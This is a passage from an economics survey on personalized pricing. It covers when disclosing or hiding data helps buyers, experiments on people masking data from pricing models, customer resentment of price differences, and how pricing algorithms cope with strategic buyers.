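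If the seller assumes that anyone who stays silent would pay 10, it charges silent buyers 10. Buyers then gain nothing by staying silent, so they may as well prove their values, and each pays the most she is willing to pay. In another equilibrium, everyone stays silent and the price remains 5.

Buyers can't do better than that as long as they must reveal everything or nothing. If the price for silent buyers were 4, everyone who valued the good above 4 would stay silent, because a buyer who proves her value has to pay that full value. The silent group would then include everyone willing to pay 5, and the seller would earn more by raising the price to 5.

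Buyers can gain if they can prove that their value for a good lies within a range. Suppose buyers with values between 5 and 10 prove only that their value is in that range, buyers with values between 2.5 and 5 do the same for theirs, and so on, with the bounds halving each time. The seller earns the most by charging the lowest value in each range. In the top range, a price of 5 sells to everyone and earns 5 per buyer, while a price of 6 sells to 80% and earns 4.8. A buyer who values the good at 8 would like the price offered to a lower range, but she can't prove that her value is below 5.

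Buyers with values above 5 pay the same as before, and almost everyone else can now buy for less than the good is worth to them. Average consumer surplus rises from 1.25 to 1.67 and profit from 2.5 to 3.33. Buyers would get 2.5 under the grouping that Bergemann and colleagues found best for them, but someone who knew every buyer's value would have to impose that grouping, whereas here buyers sort themselves.

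This result is fragile. The same kind of proof also allows an equilibrium in which every buyer reveals everything and keeps no surplus, so buyers need some way to coordinate on the right ranges. Ali and colleagues suggest that a platform or a public service could provide this, for example by verifying that a person's income lies in a certain band. Even a small dislike of disclosing would undo the arrangement. The buyers at the bottom of each range gain almost nothing, so they would drop out first. The seller would then raise the price for those who remained, and more would drop out until nobody disclosed anything.

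### Telling one shop and not the other

When shops compete, buyers can gain even if they must reveal everything or nothing, as long as they can choose separately for each shop. On the street with a shop at each end, personalized pricing cut the average price from 1 to 0.5, but people right next to a shop still paid 1.

Suppose a buyer lives within a quarter of the street's length of one shop. She proves her address to the far shop and tells the near one nothing. The far shop sees how hard she will be to win and cuts its price to zero. The near shop infers from her silence that she lives close by. It doesn't know how close, and it has to compete with a price of zero, so its best price is 0.5. Buyers nearer the middle prove their addresses to both shops and pay less than 0.5.

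By this calculation the average price is 0.375, lower than when the shops know everything, and nobody pays more than 0.5. Ali and colleagues prove that every buyer does better than under uniform pricing for a broad class of symmetric patterns of taste and any number of competing firms. These gains remain even if buyers slightly dislike giving up privacy, because disclosure now brings them a definite benefit.

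The gain depends on the nearer shop not having the buyer's profile. If a data broker sold the same profile to both shops, buyers who live next to a shop would pay 1 again. This also explains much of why Rhodes and Zhou find worse results for buyers. Their buyers make one choice for all firms before they know which product they will prefer, so they can't withhold their data from only the seller they like best.

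### Strategic and naive buyers under the same policy

The effect of a privacy policy also depends on whether buyers understand how their purchases affect later prices. Baye and Sappington (2019), in *Revealing Transactions Data to Third Parties*, model a platform on which a person buys different products from two merchants and values them equally. The platform decides whether the second merchant can see what happened with the first.

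For example, suppose 30% of buyers value each product at 10 and the rest at 4. The first merchant's product costs 3 to supply, and the second's costs nothing. With no data sharing, the first merchant charges 10, because selling to the 30% earns 2.1 per buyer and selling to everyone at 4 earns only 1. The second merchant charges 4. The table shows what a high-value buyer pays and gains under each policy.

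| Policy and buyers | First merchant charges | Second merchant charges her | Her total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No data sharing | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Data sharing, naive buyers | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Data sharing, strategic buyers | 4 | 4 | 12 |

As with Taylor's customer list, naive buyers who reveal a high value are charged more later, while strategic buyers would refuse a first price of 10, forcing the first merchant to charge 4. Data sharing therefore leaves a high-value buyer 6 worse off if buyers are naive and 6 better off if they are strategic.

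The platform's interests align with those of the strategic buyers. Baye and Sappington find that it earns the most by sharing all transaction data, which also maximizes total surplus. But in the example, the first merchant's profit falls from 2.1 to 1 when buyers are strategic.

Letting each buyer decide whether to share data does not reliably make buyers better off. Baye and Sappington find that requiring consent can harm strategic buyers, and that the results depend on how hard it is to opt in or out. Naive buyers would benefit most from privacy, but by definition they overlook how sharing affects later prices, so they miss that reason to choose it. Removing names from the data before sharing it generally harms strategic buyers too, because they can't earn a discount by refusing to buy if the next merchant doesn't know who refused.

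Even strategic buyers lose if the platform promises privacy and then leaks the data. A high-value buyer who believes the promise pays the first merchant 10 and expects to pay the second 4. The second merchant sees the record of her purchase and charges her 10.

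## How well do people hide from or mislead a pricing model?

In most models of anonymity, buyers know how hiding their data affects the price. In experiments, people judged this effect fairly well when the data was obviously related to the product, but badly when only a statistical model could detect the connection.

### Risk questions and film ratings

In the lottery experiment by Bó and colleagues, a ticket with a 50% chance of winning £5 was worth £2.50 on average. The first group, 804 people in the US whose answers trained the pricing models, had no reason to lie. The researchers used this group's choices about the ticket to calculate that the best uniform price was £1.85.

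They then built one pricing model from ten questions about risk and another from ratings of ten film genres. Each model could charge £1.09, £1.85 or £2.09. Neither predicted willingness to pay well, with the risk answers explaining 13.8% of the variation and the film ratings 11.4%. In simulations, personalized prices raised revenue by about 1% with the risk answers and 1.8% with the film ratings, so the film ratings were at least as useful to the seller.

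Each new participant received £2.20 for filling in one questionnaire, enough to buy a ticket at any of the prices. The researchers told participants only that a statistical model, built from real people's answers, would use theirs to set the price. After answering, but before seeing a price, they could pay 10p to hide their answers and get the price for anonymous buyers, which they didn't yet know was £1.85. Including the 10p fee, hiding saved a ticket buyer 14p if their price would otherwise have been £2.09, but cost them an extra 86p if it would have been £1.09.

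| Measure | Risk questions | Film ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 302 | 301 |
| Questions with changed answers, compared with the first group | 7 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Change in predicted willingness to pay | −9p | +2p (could be chance) |
| Average price the model would charge | £1.93 | £2.01 |
| Paid to hide their answers | 31.1% | 23.2% |
| Average gain from the ticket, after any hiding fee | 35p | 23p |

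The changes in the risk group mostly make sense. Participants agreed more often that they would give up large gains for security, and more of them said they would sell an investment that had lost 14% of its value. Both answers make a person look cautious, and cautious people pay less for lottery tickets. Participants also claimed to expect faster income growth, an answer associated with a higher willingness to pay. This did not hurt them, because the final model did not use that question.

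In the film group, the clearest change was a higher rating for horror. People who liked horror were willing to pay more for the ticket, so anyone who exaggerated their liking for it to get a discount made themselves seem likely to accept a higher price.

The counts of seven and two overstate the evidence somewhat. Bó and colleagues ran three tests on each question and counted it as changed if any of them was significant, so chance alone could add about one question to each count. The first group also differed in age from the later ones, and only some of the tests adjusted for this. About 18 months later, the researchers recruited two more groups of about 150 people and told them the price was fixed in advance. Compared with these groups, answers differed on four risk questions and no film questions. Smaller groups make real differences harder to detect, so four may be too low. In both comparisons,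 though, predicted willingness to pay fell in the risk group and did not clearly change in the film group.

### Why people left their film ratings exposed

The film group hid less, by about 8 percentage points, a difference that is narrowly statistically significant. Bó and colleagues had expected the film group to hide more, since people who can't see how to game a model have good reason to avoid it.

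The film group also made worse choices about when to hide. Not paying for privacy counted as the right decision if the model would have charged the person £1.85 or less. Among people who did not pay, 67% of the risk group and only 24% of the film group made the right decision. The other 76% of the film group's non-payers faced the top price.

Part of this gap would exist even if nobody had thought about the decision. More people in the film group faced the top price, so doing nothing was more often a mistake there. The difference in prices may reflect the cutoffs in the two models as well as the risk group's success in looking cautious. The same problem affects the difference in average gains, and the researchers warn against relying on the payoffs.

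Bó and colleagues consider three explanations for the lower demand for privacy. The film group may have been overconfident about gaming the model. People may also have found the film questions less sensitive, since the fixed-price groups rated their sensitivity at 1.6 out of 10, compared with 3.5 for the risk questions. The third explanation, which they find most realistic, is that film ratings seemed irrelevant to the price of a lottery ticket, so people saw little point in paying to hide them.

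Participants' guesses about the range of prices complicate that last explanation. On average, the film group thought the model's prices could run from £1.06 to £2.76, a slightly wider range than the risk group's £1.03 to £2.58. If they had believed that film ratings didn't affect the price, they should have expected a narrow range, although being asked for a lowest and a highest price may have suggested a wide one. Perhaps they accepted that ratings could affect the price but had no idea whether their own would raise or lower it. They might then have expected to pay about the anonymous price whether or not the model saw their ratings, and so had no reason to spend 10p. Under either explanation, people protect only the data whose meaning they can see.

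Hiding may also make people more comfortable buying. Among participants who saw the same price of £1.85, those who had paid for privacy were 11 percentage points more likely to buy the ticket. They may have wanted it more, or felt safer knowing that the seller had not personalized the price.

### Explaining the algorithm

If people fail because they don't understand what a model does with their data, explaining this to them should help. Hagenbach and Salas tested this in an experiment without prices, which Bó and colleagues describe as closely related to their own. An algorithm tried to guess one fact about each of 970 participants, who could hide any of their six answers to a questionnaire but could not lie.

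Each participant started a round with £3.20, paid 20p for each answer they hid, and lost £2 multiplied by the probability that the algorithm assigned to the truth. Hiding an answer was therefore worthwhile only if it lowered that probability by more than ten percentage points. The algorithm inferred nothing from a hidden answer, which made the task easier than facing a seller who treats silence as a sign of a high willingness to pay.

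Suppose the algorithm predicts whether someone is married. A married parent should hide both facts, because most people with children are married. A married person without children should hide only the marriage, because revealing that she has no children leads the algorithm to predict that she is single.

Half of the participants learned only that the algorithm would use their disclosed answers. The others also read that it had been trained on data from about 500 people and looked for correlations between answers. This explanation reduced the share of optimal choices from 37% to 31%.

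The explanation did most of its harm on questions where people's other answers didn't help the algorithm guess. For example, no other answer helped it guess a person's favorite ice cream flavor, so the best choice was to hide only the flavor. 50% of people did this without the explanation, but only 37% did with it, because people began to imagine correlations and paid to hide harmless answers. The explanation made no clear difference for marriage, where about 80% of people already saw the link with having children.

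The third case, support for nuclear power, comes closest to the film ratings. Men were more likely to support it, but few participants had noticed. The explanation raised the share who hid their gender from 30% to 41%. Hiding was the right choice for a man who supported nuclear power, but a woman who supported it should have revealed her gender, which would have misled the algorithm. Participants had learned about the correlation but not what it implied for them, and the gains and losses roughly canceled out, leaving the share of optimal choices at 22% to 23%.

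A buyer facing a pricing model wants a low estimate of her willingness to pay, not just a wrong one. She still needs to know whether each piece of her data correlates positively or negatively with willingness to pay, and she can't learn this from a general statement that the seller uses her data.

### Letting a shop remember a purchase

Buyers may find it easier to judge data about their own purchases. Heiny, Li and Tolksdorf tested this in Berlin with 96 students as buyers and 64 as sellers (*Behavior-Based Price Discrimination under Endogenous Privacy*, 2020). Two sellers stood at opposite ends of a row with six buyers between them. The product was worth 15 to every buyer, minus 1 for each step to the seller. In each of 20 rounds, buyers made two purchases, and after the first they could allow or refuse tracking at no cost.

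In one version, both sellers saw the record of any buyer who allowed tracking. In theory, everyone should allow it, because a tracked buyer's first seller then charges 4 and its rival charges 2 to lure her away, while anonymous buyers pay 6.

In the other version, only the seller who made the sale saw the record. If every buyer allowed tracking, sellers would charge their known customers 4 and strangers 2, so each buyer would want to pass as a stranger. But as more buyers hide, the price for strangers rises, and in theory nearly everyone ends up hiding and paying 6.

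| Measure | Both sellers see the record | Only the first seller sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted share allowing tracking | 100% | 0% |
| Actual share allowing tracking | 67% | 65% |
| Average second price for a seller's known customers | 4.12 | 3.97 |
| Average second price for anonymous buyers | 4.19 | 4.02 |
| Average second price for the rival's known customers | 3.28 | none |

About two-thirds of buyers allowed tracking in both versions, as if they had ignored who would see the data, but the prices make their behavior look more sensible. When only the first seller saw the record, known customers paid about the same as anonymous ones, so on average, allowing tracking cost buyers nothing. Sellers departed further from the theory than buyers did in this version, because they failed to exploit the customers they recognized. When both sellers saw the record, the third of buyers who refused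 tracking gave up a discount of about 0.9 from the rival. For those near the middle of the row, the discount could be worth the extra steps.

Buyers also learned during the experiment. When only the first seller saw the record, fewer buyers allowed tracking in the second half, but there was no such change when both sellers saw it. *We Value Your Privacy*, the later journal version of the study, links this to prices, because sellers at first rewarded loyalty and buyers shifted toward hiding once sellers began using prices to attract their rivals' customers. It attributes the remaining gap between theory and behavior to people who always hid or always disclosed, whatever the rules.

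These buyers saw the consequences of their choices 20 times, while the lottery buyers decided only once. Porat's gift-card participants could also see prices respond, and they too hid purchases more often than refusals.

### From the laboratory to the shop

The film group probably resisted the model better than ordinary shoppers would. Bó and colleagues point out that their experiment created the best conditions for a strategic response, because participants knew that their answers would affect the price, whereas many shoppers don't know that their data can affect what they are charged. Lying also carried no penalty in the experiment. A shopper who misrepresents her tastes may have to spend time looking at things she doesn't want, and may get worse recommendations afterwards.

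The small stakes could bias the results the other way, since the gap between the two higher ticket prices was 24p and people might think harder about a $400 flight. Real shoppers can also look up advice or copy a friend's trick. The experiments are therefore weak evidence of how many people will mask their data in a real market. They are better evidence of what makes masking harder, because the lottery participants had the same product and the same three prices whichever questionnaire they filled in.

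Records of real privacy choices, by contrast, show how many people hide but not whether they understood the consequences. Bó and colleagues caution against treating low use of a privacy option as proof that buyers don't want privacy. In their film group, most of those who declined the option would have faced a lower price if they had accepted it.

### Do the usual tricks lower prices?

In April 2026, a customer complained to JetBlue that a ticket had gone up by $230 in a day. The airline suggested clearing the browser's cache and cookies or booking in a private window, then deleted the post, as Fortune (2026) reported. The reply appeared to confirm the common belief that these steps help, but it isn't evidence that they do, since fares also rise with demand.

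A proper test compares two browsers at the same moment. Consumer Reports did this in 2016 with 372 pairs of flight searches, each with one ordinary browser and one without cookies. According to SlashGear's *Can You Really Save Money By Booking Flights In Incognito Mode?*, 330 pairs returned the same price. Time reports that the browser without cookies showed the higher fare in 59% of the other pairs, or about 25 of 42, a split that chance could easily produce. Kayak, a travel search site, attributed the differences to fares changing in the seconds between searches. The test did not cover airlines' own websites, so it provides no evidence about JetBlue's.

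A later audit found a small benefit from private browsing. Crowd Dynamics Lab's *Your Browsing History May Cost You* (2025) summarizes the study, in which researchers created artificial shoppers with different browsing histories and had them search Kayak for the same flights between about 112 pairs of cities over several months. The shopper in private mode generally saw the lowest prices. Other profiles could expect to pay several dollars more at some ticket sellers, but much smaller differences at others. The researchers chose the private profile as their benchmark because it had the lowest prices, which may exaggerate the gaps a little. Still, repeated searches over months are better evidence than 42 mismatched pairs. The result does not necessarily contradict Kayak's account, since the differences seemed to depend on the companies selling tickets through the site.

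Private browsing also hides less than many people assume. A website may be able to recognize a device without cookies by its fingerprint, the combination of details such as screen size, language, plug-ins and software version that it can read from the browser. For *An Empirical Study on Price Differentiation Based on System Fingerprints* (2017), Hupperich, Tatang and colleagues built a program that could imitate 332 real fingerprints and used it to search several accommodation sites and a car rental site. The apparent location affected prices more clearly than the fingerprint, which altered them only in isolated cases.

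That makes a virtual private network the most promising of the usual tricks, at least for travel bookings. An older study suggests the same for online shops. Mikians, Gyarmati and colleagues (2013), in *Crowd-assisted Search for Price Discrimination in E-Commerce*, found several retailers whose prices for the same product varied by 10% to 30% across locations and browser settings, and a few cases where one price was double another. Neither study followed a shopper through to payment, when a billing or delivery address may reveal her real location. Prices may also differ between countries because of costs and taxes, rather than estimates of willingness to pay.

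The evidence on whether switching devices changes the price is mixed. Bó and colleagues cite German and European reports that airlines charged more to people using Macs or mobile phones, but Hupperich and colleagues found that device settings had no systematic effect on prices at the sites they tested. Both findings are old enough that sellers may have changed their methods since.

Shoppers who hide can also miss discounts. *Dynamic flight pricing*, an article on the travel site Million Mile Secrets, describes a Northeastern University study in which logged-in customers saw lower hotel prices, which a shopper who always browses privately would never see. Time reports that after the 2016 test, Consumer Reports advised searching in at least two browsers. Shoppers can then take the lower price without knowing how the seller sets its prices.

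## What does losing buyers' trust cost?

A buyer who feels cheated can stop buying even if she knows nothing about how the seller sets its prices and doesn't expect her refusal to bring a lower price. She may give up products that are worth more to her than they cost. The seller can lose much more than one sale, because she may also stop buying its other products.

### Customers who saw that they had overpaid

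The best evidence comes from a randomized experiment at a mail-order retailer that sold durable goods such as software, electronics and clothing. In *Price Stickiness and Customer Antagonism*, Anderson and Simester (2010) followed more than 50,000 customers for 28 months after each received one of two versions of a catalog with 86 products. According to a summary quoted in Roberto's *How To Anger Your Best Customers* (2012), 36 of the products were on sale in both versions, at an average of 62% off in one and 34% off in the other.

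Among customers who had recently paid more for a product they now saw discounted, those who saw the deeper discounts placed 14.8% fewer orders over the 28 months than those who saw the smaller ones. TIME reports that 34% of the deeper-discount group ordered nothing, compared with 27% of the smaller-discount group. By these figures, about 10% fewer people ordered, and those who did ordered about 6% less often, so most of the loss came from people who ordered nothing.

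They also bought less of the retailer's other products, which Anderson and Simester describe as an apparent boycott. The deeper discounts lowered the firm's overall profit by about $155,000. The researchers found the same pattern at a second company that sold a different kind of product.

The reaction was strongest among the most valuable customers, those who had bought most recently and at the highest prices. Average revenue per customer in this group fell by more than $90. Anderson compares them to the people who paid $599 for the first iPhone in 2007 and saw Apple cut the price to $399 within months. Devoted customers, whose future orders are worth the most, also have the most to resent when the price falls, because they buy early and at full price.

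The reaction was strongest among people whose purchases were recent and expensive. Resentment explains this better than TIME's suggestion that some shoppers take a deep discount as a sign of poor quality. Doubts about quality should put off anyone who saw the catalog, whether or not they had recently paid more.

The experiment tested prices that changed over time, not personalized prices. A customer who had paid full price could buy again at the discount, like everyone else with the same catalog. Under personalized pricing, she might learn that a stranger is being offered a lower price that she can't get. That could make her angrier, but she is less likely to find out than the customers in the experiment, whose catalog showed them the lower price.

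Xie (2026), in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, compares the 14.8% fall in orders with the 19% profit gain that Dubé and Misra predicted from personalized prices. One figure can't be subtracted from the other, because the markets and the price changes were different. But the comparison does show that a short pricing test can miss later losses. A seller that counts only first purchases will record the extra revenue from personalization but not the orders it loses over the next two years.

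Price changes don't always drive buyers away. Courty and Pagliero, in *Price Variation Antagonism and Firm Pricing Policies* (2010), studied a firm that had tried several pricing schemes, some more responsive to demand than others. At the same average price, people bought more when prices varied more. The chance to buy when prices were low outweighed any annoyance. In three earlier catalog experiments, Anderson and Simester's *Long Run Effects of Promotion Depth* found that deeper discounts raised later purchases by first-time customers but reduced them among established ones.

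### When another buyer pays less

Leibbrandt's laboratory experiment in *Behavioral Constraints on Pricing* (2016; final version published in 2020) comes closer to personalized pricing. The 645 participants first bid for ten real goods, including pralines and DVDs, in auctions where it was best to bid what a good was worth to them. Most then joined groups of one seller and two customers. In each of ten rounds, the seller saw both customers' bids for one of the goods and offered each customer a price.

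In one version, customers saw only their own price. In another, they also saw the other customer's price, and sellers knew this. The table covers cases where the two customers had bid different amounts.

| What sellers did | Prices private | Prices public |
|---|---|---|
| Charged the two customers different prices | 77% | 34% |
| Charged the lower bidder at least $1 more than they had bid | 36% | 64% |

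Public prices made sellers much more cautious, which hurt customers with low valuations. A seller who wanted to charge one customer $15 would often quote the other $15 too, even if the second customer had bid $3, because losing the small sale was better than risking the large one. This caution persisted under competition. When two sellers served the same two customers, making prices public cut the share of unequal offers from 71% to 49%.

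Sellers had good reason to worry. The next table shows how often customers accepted an offer when they could see the other customer's price.

| The other customer's price was | Accepted a price below their own bid | Accepted a price above their own bid |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | 41% | 14% |
| The same | 54% | 12% |
| Higher | 57% | 24% |

Leibbrandt found that customers were less likely to accept a good offer if somebody else was getting a better one. Since the sellers chose the prices, customers who were charged more than the other person may also have had worse offers in other respects. After adjusting for the price and the customer's bid, he still found that acceptance dropped by about 10.5 percentage points. Charging different prices earned sellers about 54 cents more per round when prices were private, but he found no clear gain when prices were public.

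The last row of the table is harder to explain by a dislike of unfair pricing. Customers who paid less than the other person did not object, and were about twice as likely to buy something priced above their own bid. Customers also rarely paid more to be treated equally. Where two sellers competed and prices were public, they made 133 of their 138 purchases from the cheaper seller and only three from a more expensive seller who charged both customers the same. Leibbrandt cites older surveys in which many people said that sellers should not charge different buyers different prices, and that buyers should avoid those who do, but his participants avoided a seller mainly when they paid more themselves.

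### Why a lower price for someone else matters

One explanation is that buyers judge a price against a reference price, which may be what they paid last time or what someone else is paying now. In Leibbrandt's version, a buyer who values a good at v, pays p and sees another buyer pay o acts as if her gain were

(v − p) + b(o − p),

where b measures how much the comparison matters to her. Suppose b is 0.5 and she is asked to pay 8 for something worth 10 to her, while someone else pays 4. She gains 2 from the purchase and loses 0.5 × 4 = 2 from the comparison, so she might as well refuse. Heidhues and Kőszegi build a related idea into a model of a monopolist whose customers feel a loss when they pay more than other prices the firm might have charged. The firm may do best to keep its price fixed even when its costs change.

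Buyers might instead take someone else's lower price as a sign that the good is worth less than they thought. Leibbrandt tested this by telling some customers how much the other customer had bid, so that they could learn nothing more about the good's value from the other customer's price. They still accepted fewer good offers when the other customer paid less (39%) than when both paid the same (53%).

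He also tested whether people were punishing the seller's motives. Some customers were told that the seller knew their bids, which made it much easier to tell when the seller was trying to charge them as much as possible. They accepted 30% of offers, compared with 31% for customers who weren't told. But this seller was another participant in the room, using a number the experimenter had supplied. A company that has tracked a customer's browsing for months may provoke stronger feelings.

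Reference prices can also adjust. *Reference-Dependent Pricing* (Xu, 2026) reports an experiment on more than 800 vending machines in which fewer people came to buy immediately after a price increase, but their numbers then recovered. In contrast, customers in Anderson and Simester's study were still buying less after 28 months. People may find it easier to get used to a higher price that everyone pays than to forgive a seller for overcharging them, though snacks and mail-order goods differ in many other ways.

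The reason for a price difference probably also matters, but few experiments compare reactions to different reasons. Anderson and Simester (2008), in *Does Demand Fall When Customers Perceive That Prices Are Unfair*, tested higher prices for larger sizes of women's clothing. Customers who needed those sizes thought the difference unfair, and charging it reduced gross profit by 6% to 8%. Bó and colleagues varied the data used to set their lottery prices, but they measured how people changed or hid their answers, not whether they resented the prices. It is still unclear whether a buyer would mind a price based on her purchases less than one based on her postcode or income.

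### Suspecting a seller that has done nothing

Buyers usually can't see what others pay, so they have to guess whether a price is personalized. *Is Your Price Personalized?* (Aflaki and Zhang, 2025) models a firm that sells a limited stock over two periods. The firm either uses first-period purchases to personalize second-period prices or always charges everyone the same price. Customers don't know which kind of firm it is or how much stock it has. If they suspect that it personalizes prices, they may hold off buying to avoid revealing how much they would pay.

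Suppose a traveler thinks there is a 50% chance that an airline personalizes its fares. If it doesn't, it quotes a high fare only when few seats are left, which happens 30% of the time. If it does, it always quotes her a high fare, because her profile suggests she can afford one. When she sees a high fare, she should raise her estimate of the chance that the airline personalizes to 1/(1 + 0.3), or about 77%.

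Nobody gains when a traveler refuses a fare because she thinks it was personalized, when it was high only because few seats were left. *Personalizing the Prices While Keeping Customers Happy*, a 2023 Duke University article by Aflaki and Zhang, describes a business traveler who makes this mistake and puts off buying, while a student can't afford the seat, so the plane leaves with it empty.

Aflaki and Zhang prove that a firm cannot fully remove customers' doubts through price alone. A firm that charges everyone the same can reassure people by cutting its price well below the most profitable level, but too many people may then compete for the stock, and those who value it most can miss out. A truthful notice that stock is low can work better. In the airline example, either kind of airline would charge the traveler a high fare when few seats are left, so the notice brings her estimate back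 to 50%. A notice that plenty of seats remain would convince her that the high fare was personal.

Aflaki and Zhang find conditions under which this simple signal raises the firm's revenue and also benefits customers. The firm has to choose the threshold well, since customers learn very little from a label that appears on nearly everything or nearly nothing. Customers also have to believe the label. Aflaki and Zhang admit that it would be complicated for an outsider to check whether firms report their stock honestly, and a customer who sees a "two left" notice stay up for a week has reason to ignore the next one.

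A public list price can also help convince buyers that they are not overpaying. Xu and Dukes (2022), in *Personalization from Customer Data Aggregation Using List Price*, consider buyers who are unsure what a product is worth to them and suspect that the seller, with data on many customers, knows better. Personal discounts can raise doubts and prompt buyers to look elsewhere. As a result, better information about buyers can reduce a seller's profit, according to Liu, Shin and Zhou (2026) in *A Consumer Acquisition Dilemma*. In their model, the extra searching wastes effort and leaves buyers no better off. These effects may explain why some firms with plenty of data keep their pricing simple.

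### What happened after the public complaints

In 2000, Amazon charged customers different prices for the same DVDs. After some customers compared prices in internet forums and complained, the company stopped the practice and gave refunds.

Instacart's price tests provoked a similar reaction on a much larger scale. The company had offered the tests to retailers since 2023, AP reports, but few shoppers could have noticed them until volunteers compared their carts in an audit. Consumer Reports' *Investigate Instacart's AI pricing of groceries* (2025), a petition based on the audit, collected more than 42,000 signatures. It estimated that the average price differences could amount to about $1,200 a year for a household of four.

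The audit appeared on December 9, 2025. The same day, a senator announced a bill to ban individual prices based on personal data. At least 12 members of Congress wrote to Instacart or the FTC within two weeks, according to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*. On December 22, Instacart ended the price tests but continued to let retailers and food brands test different promotions and discounts on different customers.

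Instacart's sales show little sign of this anger. MarketBeat reports that orders in the last quarter of 2025 rose 16% from a year earlier, to 89.5 million. According to Instacart's letter to shareholders, about 10 million customers ordered in December, so even if everyone who signed the petition was a customer, they made up less than half a percent of that month's buyers. According to secwatch.observer's *Instacart to be acquired by DoorDash for ~$17B* (2026), orders in the third quarter of 2026 were 10% higher than a year earlier, and the chief executive called it the company's best quarter since it went public.

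These totals rule out a mass boycott but not a smaller loss. If one customer in twenty had reacted as strongly as the customers in Anderson and Simester's study, orders would have fallen by about 0.7%, too little to detect in a company growing by 16%. The last quarter of 2025 included only about three weeks after the audit, and Instacart ended the tests before most people had to decide whether to leave. Instacart also agreed in December to refund $60 million in an unrelated case about delivery fees and subscriptions, so even a visible drop would have been hard to attribute to the price tests.

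In July 2025, Delta Air Lines' president told investors that AI was helping set about 3% of its domestic fares and that the airline aimed for 20% by the end of the year. Three senators asked whether this meant setting prices for individual customers. Delta replied that it did not use personal data to set individual fares and had no plans to. As in Aflaki and Zhang's model, people outside the company could not tell from a fare whether the algorithm was responding to demand for the flight or to the person looking at it.

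### Lower prices for some, no sale for others

Fear of a backlash seems to hold sellers back. In *Personalized Pricing*, Antonie, Bruno and colleagues (2025) list it and the risk of regulation among the reasons why finely personalized prices are not yet widespread. At Instacart, the risk of regulation may have mattered more than a backlash from buyers, since politicians reacted within hours and orders kept growing.

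Whether this restraint helps buyers depends on what the seller does instead. In the earlier one-visit market, 60% of buyers value a good at 10 and 40% at 4, and a seller that can tell them apart charges them 10 and 4. Suppose high-value buyers can see the lower price and resent it, as in Leibbrandt's formula, while low-value buyers don't care what others pay. The table shows the seller's best response for three strengths of resentment, b. The surplus figures count only money.

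| Resentment (b) | High-value buyers pay | Low-value buyers pay | Profit | Consumer surplus | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 7.6 | 0 | 7.6 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 4 | 6.4 | 1.2 | 7.6 |
| 1 | 10 | do not buy | 6 | 0 | 6 |

Moderate resentment forces the seller to charge high-value buyers less. When resentment is stronger, high-value buyers would pay no more than 7 while others pay 4. The seller would earn 5.8 from those two prices, so it charges everyone 10 instead and earns 6. High-value buyers then save nothing, and low-value buyers don't buy. The seller switches to the single price when b, the strength of resentment, exceeds 0.8.

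Even the gain in the middle row is doubtful. High-value buyers each keep 2 in money, but if their resentment counts as a real loss, it cancels the whole amount.

The effect of resentment also depends on the mix of buyers. If only 30% value the good at 10, the best uniform price is 4 and the seller never gains by turning low-value buyers away, so stronger resentment only brings the price for high-value buyers closer to 4.

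In Leibbrandt's experiment, sellers who charged both customers the same price often gave up the sale to the lower bidder. When the customers' bids were more than $7 apart, that single price fell between the bids 83% of the time if prices were public, compared with 43% if they were private. The higher bidder then paid less than they had bid, while the lower bidder was priced out.

Sellers can also avoid the choice by making prices harder to compare. A shopper without a coupon pays more than a shopper with one, but may never learn that the coupon exists. The shopper with the coupon knows she is paying less than the list price, and Leibbrandt's customers were more willing to buy when they thought someone else was paying more.

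## How do pricing algorithms adapt to buyers who try to influence them?

An algorithm that learns prices from purchases can't distinguish a buyer who finds a price too high from one who is holding out for a better offer. If it treats every refusal as evidence that the price is too high, buyers can get it to charge too little by holding out. Computer scientists have been designing algorithms that lose less revenue to such buyers since at least 2013. Much of this work concerns online advertising, where one advertiser may buy thousands of ad slots a day and is sometimes the only bidder.

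Researchers judge a pricing algorithm by its regret, the revenue it loses compared with always charging the single price that would have earned the most. An algorithm learns successfully if its average regret per offer shrinks toward zero as the number of offers grows.

### How refusals pull the price down

*Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) studies an algorithm that starts at the highest price any buyer might pay, cuts the price by a fixed percentage after each refusal, and keeps it unchanged after a purchase.

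Suppose the price starts at 10 and falls by 20% after each refusal, and a buyer who values the good at 8 gets 20 offers. If she is naive, she refuses 10 and then pays 8 every time. If she is strategic, she keeps refusing until another refusal would cost her more than it saves. The table shows the best she can do if she is patient, counting all gains equally, and if she is impatient, counting each gain half as much as one a round earlier.

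| Buyer | Refusals | Price she then pays | Seller's revenue | Loss compared with always charging 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1 | 8.00 | 152 | 8 |
| Strategic, impatient | 2 | 6.40 | 115 | 45 |
| Strategic, patient | 7 | 2.10 | 27 | 133 |

The algorithm did fairly well against the patient buyer by the usual definition of regret. She accepted nothing above 2.10, so the best fixed price in hindsight looks like 2.10, which would have earned 42 instead of 27. Amin and colleagues therefore use strategic regret, which compares the seller's revenue with what the best fixed price would have earned from a naive buyer. The last column of the table shows the strategic regret.

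Smaller price cuts make refusing less rewarding. Over 1,000 offers, the impatient buyer still refuses only twice if each refusal cuts the price by 20%, and the seller earns about 6,390. If each refusal cuts the price by 5%, she refuses six times and then pays 7.35, and the seller earns about 7,310. With the smaller cuts, she makes four fewer purchases and pays about 15% more for each of the others. Amin and colleagues recommend smaller cuts for longer relationships, about 9% for 100 offers and 1% for 10,000.

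### Why the seller needs impatient buyers

Amin and colleagues measure a buyer's patience by adding up how much each round counts for the buyer, and they call the total the buyer's horizon. If each round counts 90% as much as the one before, the horizon is at most 10 rounds, however long the relationship lasts. If each counts 99% as much, the horizon is at most 100 rounds.

For any pricing algorithm, there are provably buyers against whom the seller's regret is at least one-twelfth of the buyer's horizon multiplied by the highest possible value. With values up to 10 and a horizon of 100 rounds, that minimum is about 83, which hardly matters over a million sales. But if the buyer doesn't discount the future, her horizon is the whole relationship, and the seller's average loss per round doesn't shrink as the relationship gets longer.

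A perfectly patient buyer can behave throughout as if she valued the good less, and she will do so whenever she gains from it. The seller is in effect making a single sale, in which it announces a pricing rule and she chooses which kind of buyer to imitate. The seller could still learn her value by charging random prices, which give her no reason to lie, but it couldn't use what it learned because she would start lying as soon as her choices affected the price.

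These results assume that the seller doesn't discount the future. In *The Power of Menus in Dynamic Pricing*, Zuo (2026) cites a related result that when the seller and buyer are equally patient, the seller does best by charging the same price throughout. Acquisti and Varian found much the same for two visits.

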